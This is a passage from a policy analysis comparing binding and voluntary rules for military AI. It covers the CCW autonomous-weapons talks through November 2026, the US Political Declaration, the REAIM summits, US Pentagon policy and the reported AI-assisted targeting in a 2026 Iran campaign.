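The communiqué calls it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" and commits its supporters to promoting "the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. It also invokes the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Docherty and Wareham judged the communiqué "significantly stronger" than the US declaration.

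That is true of the communiqué's aim, but the communiqué is itself a political text, no more binding than the declaration. It gives armies no guidance on testing weapons or training operators, while the US declaration gives general guidance on both. HRW prefers the communiqué because it treats voluntary commitments as a step towards law. The communiqué does not specify where states should negotiate, but its mention of "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW left room for HRW's proposal.

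### The talks stay in Geneva

States did not take up HRW's proposal. In 2023, CCW members gave their expert group three years to draft elements of an instrument by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The same year, 164 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons from Austria and 43 co-sponsors, according to the ICRC. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

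A later resolution opened informal talks in New York. According to Stop Killer Robots, states outside the CCW could take part, and nobody could use the consensus rule to block discussion of ethics and human rights. But the Assembly did not become the negotiating forum. A 2025 resolution, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed, asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation".

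Support for a treaty grew while the CCW's procedures stayed cumbersome. The annual meeting of CCW members in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later, 76 had, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

In 2022, HRW called the CCW "incapable of producing a credible outcome", but in January 2026 its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* asked members to continue work on the draft and agree in November to negotiate a treaty. Switzerland also favored this route, calling the CCW the most suitable forum. In an August statement carried in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN and the ICRC said the November conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding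 rules. The ICRC considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

In her statement on 1 September, Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, because "anything less" would undo their progress. She still wanted a ban on weapons that target people and references to human rights law, but said these could wait for the negotiations. The group adopted its report by consensus a few days later, as its chair told a preparatory meeting in a United Nations transcript. The report was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for cutting references to:

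- the design and development of weapons;
- ethical considerations;
- international law beyond humanitarian law;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

HRW nevertheless called the result "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". This is hard to reconcile with its position a few days earlier. Presumably it now cared more about starting negotiations than about the wording, which negotiators could still improve. But under the consensus rule, the same governments could reject the same passages again.

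The report also states that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The United States did not block this statement, although the ten measures in its own declaration do not mention human control and mention judgment only in the measure on training.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 12 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol to the CCW. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, arguing that states could adopt and update such rules faster as technology changed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings,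 according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

The talks ended on 21 November, with members telling the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The seven states did not get the negotiations they wanted, but the United States did not get everything it wanted either, since the work will take two years instead of five and could still lead to a treaty.

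Most of the countries that took a side wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from midway through the conference. According to Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. The coalition put worldwide support at 130 countries and opposition at about a dozen.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate decision to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

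HRW's 2022 analysis of the CCW has held up well. The 70 members that were ready to negotiate in September were a majority, and under the voting rules HRW proposed, they could have started without Russia or the United States. They would still have had trouble getting either country to join. But HRW underestimated what the CCW could produce, since treaty supporters now have a draft that Russia and the United States accepted at least as a basis for further work.

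The day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue "elsewhere", as HRW had four years earlier. Supporters could take the draft to a new forum. If they stay in the CCW, any one member can still block a binding protocol when the experts finish in 2028.

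## The case for voluntary rules and their record

The declaration's supporters presented it as a basis for further work rather than a finished set of rules. Steene and Jenks, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, call it the "beginning of a process" that should lead to strong international norms. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said it "creates a community for all states to exchange best practices" (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the most favourable outside assessment. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) acknowledges that the declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework, but calls it "a blueprint for a growing consensus".

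The strongest case for voluntary rules is that governments can agree on them quickly, and that they can include states that would never sign a treaty. They can also cover all military AI, not just weapons, and armies that follow them may gradually turn them into settled practice.

### Speed and membership

The declaration gained most of its public endorsements in November 2023. No state had publicly endorsed it by October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements, and the State Department counted 47 later that month. The total reached 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024 and 58 by 27 November 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still listed 58 in March 2026.

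The declaration went from a US draft to 32 endorsements in less than nine months. CCW members needed about five years of talks to agree on their eleven guiding principles, which are also non-binding, so the declaration owed much of its speed to avoiding the CCW's consensus rule. HRW responds that treaty negotiators can avoid that rule too, as they did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Voluntary rules are still faster because treaties also need ratification, but the advantage is smaller than the CCW's record suggests.

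The claim about membership is partly right. The declaration's endorsers include the United States, which rejects a treaty, and Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. CNAS notes that more than half of the endorsing states are European, but that the rest come from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and that several are not US treaty allies. However, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was "notably absent" in November 2023. India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Russia were also missing from the list the U.S. State Department (2023) published that month. The declaration therefore has much the same weakness as a treaty that several of the main military powers have not joined.

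HRW would also ask what the states that joined gave up, and the United States gave up very little. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles, and Directive 3000.09 already required senior officials to review autonomous weapons. CNAS says the February draft "essentially restated" existing US policy. The declaration can change more in countries that had no such policy, but these include Malawi and San Marino, which are unlikely to be building advanced military AI.

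### Rules for everything from payroll to targeting

The declaration's breadth is an advantage, because the treaty HRW proposes would not cover much of the AI that armies now use in war. But HRW argues in its June 2026 briefing that military AI includes very different applications, which "call for distinct responses".

Steene and Jenks explain the measure on safeguards with the example of a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong. The software reacts much faster than a person could, which makes the launch safer. HRW worries about the same speed in targeting, because it leaves people no time to check. A rule broad enough to cover both cases can give little guidance on when a person should be involved. Governments could solve this by adding specific rules for targeting, and the declaration allows them to adopt "additional measures".

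### Whether the norms have hardened

The US principles have spread. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO's principles are substantially similar, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. Many of the same ideas then reached states outside the alliance through the declaration.

There is less evidence that voluntary rules have become stricter. The declaration itself became weaker on human judgment and nuclear weapons during 2023. CNAS urged the United States to build consensus on the nuclear norm. But RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States passed up a chance to reinforce their 2022 commitment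 to human control, though this did not amount to withdrawing it.

Repeated practice can entrench bad habits as easily as good ones. Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" as armies get used to less human judgment and treat software's probability estimates as if they were legal assessments.

The clearest case of voluntary policy leading to binding law comes from the US. Congress now requires the defence secretary to report any change to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. It also requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. Binding duties followed Pentagon policy, much as supporters of voluntary rules would hope. But these duties concern the directive rather than the declaration, and they became binding because Congress wrote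 them into law.

### The plenary and the promised information

The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first plenary, on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin reports that the endorsing states developed plans for three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. This was the exchange of practice that Steene and Jenks had promised. But attendance and plans are weak evidence of success, because they don't show whether any army changed how it tests or deploys AI.

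The endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about implementation, which could have filled that gap. But the declaration sets no deadline or format, so a government can claim to have kept its promise by publishing a single page.

### US policy since 2025

It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the declaration. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer describes the declaration alongside the CCW talks and mentions no US withdrawal. The administration still argues for non-binding rules at the CCW, so it has not abandoned the voluntary approach. But a government can drop a political commitment by no longer mentioning it, whereas leaving a treaty usually requires formal notice.

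The administration's priority is faster adoption. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy called "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". He also told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

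Anthropic's safeguard was stricter than both the declaration and US policy, which does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Such a limit is fragile in a private contract, since the customer can press the supplier to remove it.

On 3 March, HRW published a dispatch by Verity Coyle and Anna Bacciarelli titled "US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing". The January order gives some support to that title because it was meant to remove limits that suppliers had imposed. But the order did not approve any autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still required a senior review unless an official waived it.

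The directive may change as well. On 5 June, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. It set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, with annual reviews to follow. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

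The memorandum never mentions the declaration, but parts of the two documents are similar. Trump wants military AI to be rigorously tested and personnel to learn its limitations. He also wants systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability stays within the military chain of command instead of passing to external regulators. The declaration takes the same approach to audits.

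But Trump also ordered agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the order's effect depends largely on whether the Pentagon counts its own reviews among those barriers. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). HRW considers the present rules too weak in those three areas, among others.

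### The later REAIM summits

The REAIM summits are a second test of voluntary rules, and support for them has also weakened. The second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced "Pathways to Action". Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed at first, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Pakistan and Ukraine but not the United States or China.

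| Voluntary text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague (2023) | 57 or more | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul (2024) | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña (2026) | 45 | No | No |

The 2026 text asked for little that the United States had not already accepted. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States were to share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The US refusal therefore weakens the argument that non-binding rules keep reluctant powers involved. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, points to worsening relations between the United States and China and to new tensions between the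 United States and Europe, including over Greenland. If these explain the refusal, support for even a text with weak obligations depends on diplomatic relations at the time.

Governments at the summit also left out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. The summit ended without any indication that there would be a fourth summit.

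### A test case: Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The US-led air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly combined Palantir's Maven software with Anthropic's Claude and used them to help choose targets and munitions.

This was decision support, so HRW's treaty would not cover it as long as people really made the decisions. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. The declaration does cover this use, which is the best argument for its breadth, but using AI this way does not in itself breach it.

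Several of the declaration's measures are relevant. Target selection is plainly a "high-consequence" application, so senior officials should have overseen the system's development and deployment. The requirement for "explicit, well-defined uses" is harder to apply to Claude, a general-purpose model that can summarise a report or suggest a target. To check compliance, an outsider would need answers to questions like these:

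| Measure | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|
| Senior oversight (C) | Who approved Claude for targeting work, and on what evidence |
| Training (G) | How long officers spent on each suggestion, and how often they rejected one |
| Defined uses (H) | Which tasks the Pentagon had approved the model for |
| Testing (I) | How often it made mistakes in conditions like those in Iran, including after updates |
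| Safeguards (J) | How quickly staff noticed bad suggestions, and what they did next |

The Pentagon has the answers, but the declaration doesn't give outsiders a right to see them. The annual report to Congress covers lethal autonomous weapons, so it doesn't have to mention Maven, though congressional committees can ask about it.

The public evidence mostly concerns the system's importance. HRW cites senior officials who credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, as well as Pentagon figures showing a surge in Maven's use. Some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian casualties on over-reliance on AI. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These concerns are serious but can't establish whether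 the United States followed the declaration, because a system's accuracy over a few weeks doesn't reliably show how well it was tested.

The reporting on Israel's Lavender system is the kind of evidence that would help, because it reveals more about human judgment than a general assurance of "appropriate care" could. Journalists at +972 Magazine, who spoke to insiders, reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the software suggested, often checking only that the target was male.

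Making the ten measures binding would not by itself solve this problem. Other parties would gain a legal right to complain, but they would still need inspections or mandatory reports to know whether they had grounds. The moratorium HRW proposed in June would be easier to monitor in one respect, since officials have openly said they use AI to find targets. But outsiders would still struggle to tell whether an AI suggestion was the "basis" for a particular strike.

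### The understanding between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

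For supporters of voluntary rules, this is encouraging. It involves China and directly concerns the human role in military decisions.

But neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even its scope is uncertain, because the article describes it both as covering "any military decisions made by AI" and as stopping AI from launching major strikes on its own. An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the broader version but probably not the narrower one. Unless the two governments clarify the scope, they could disagree about which version they accepted.
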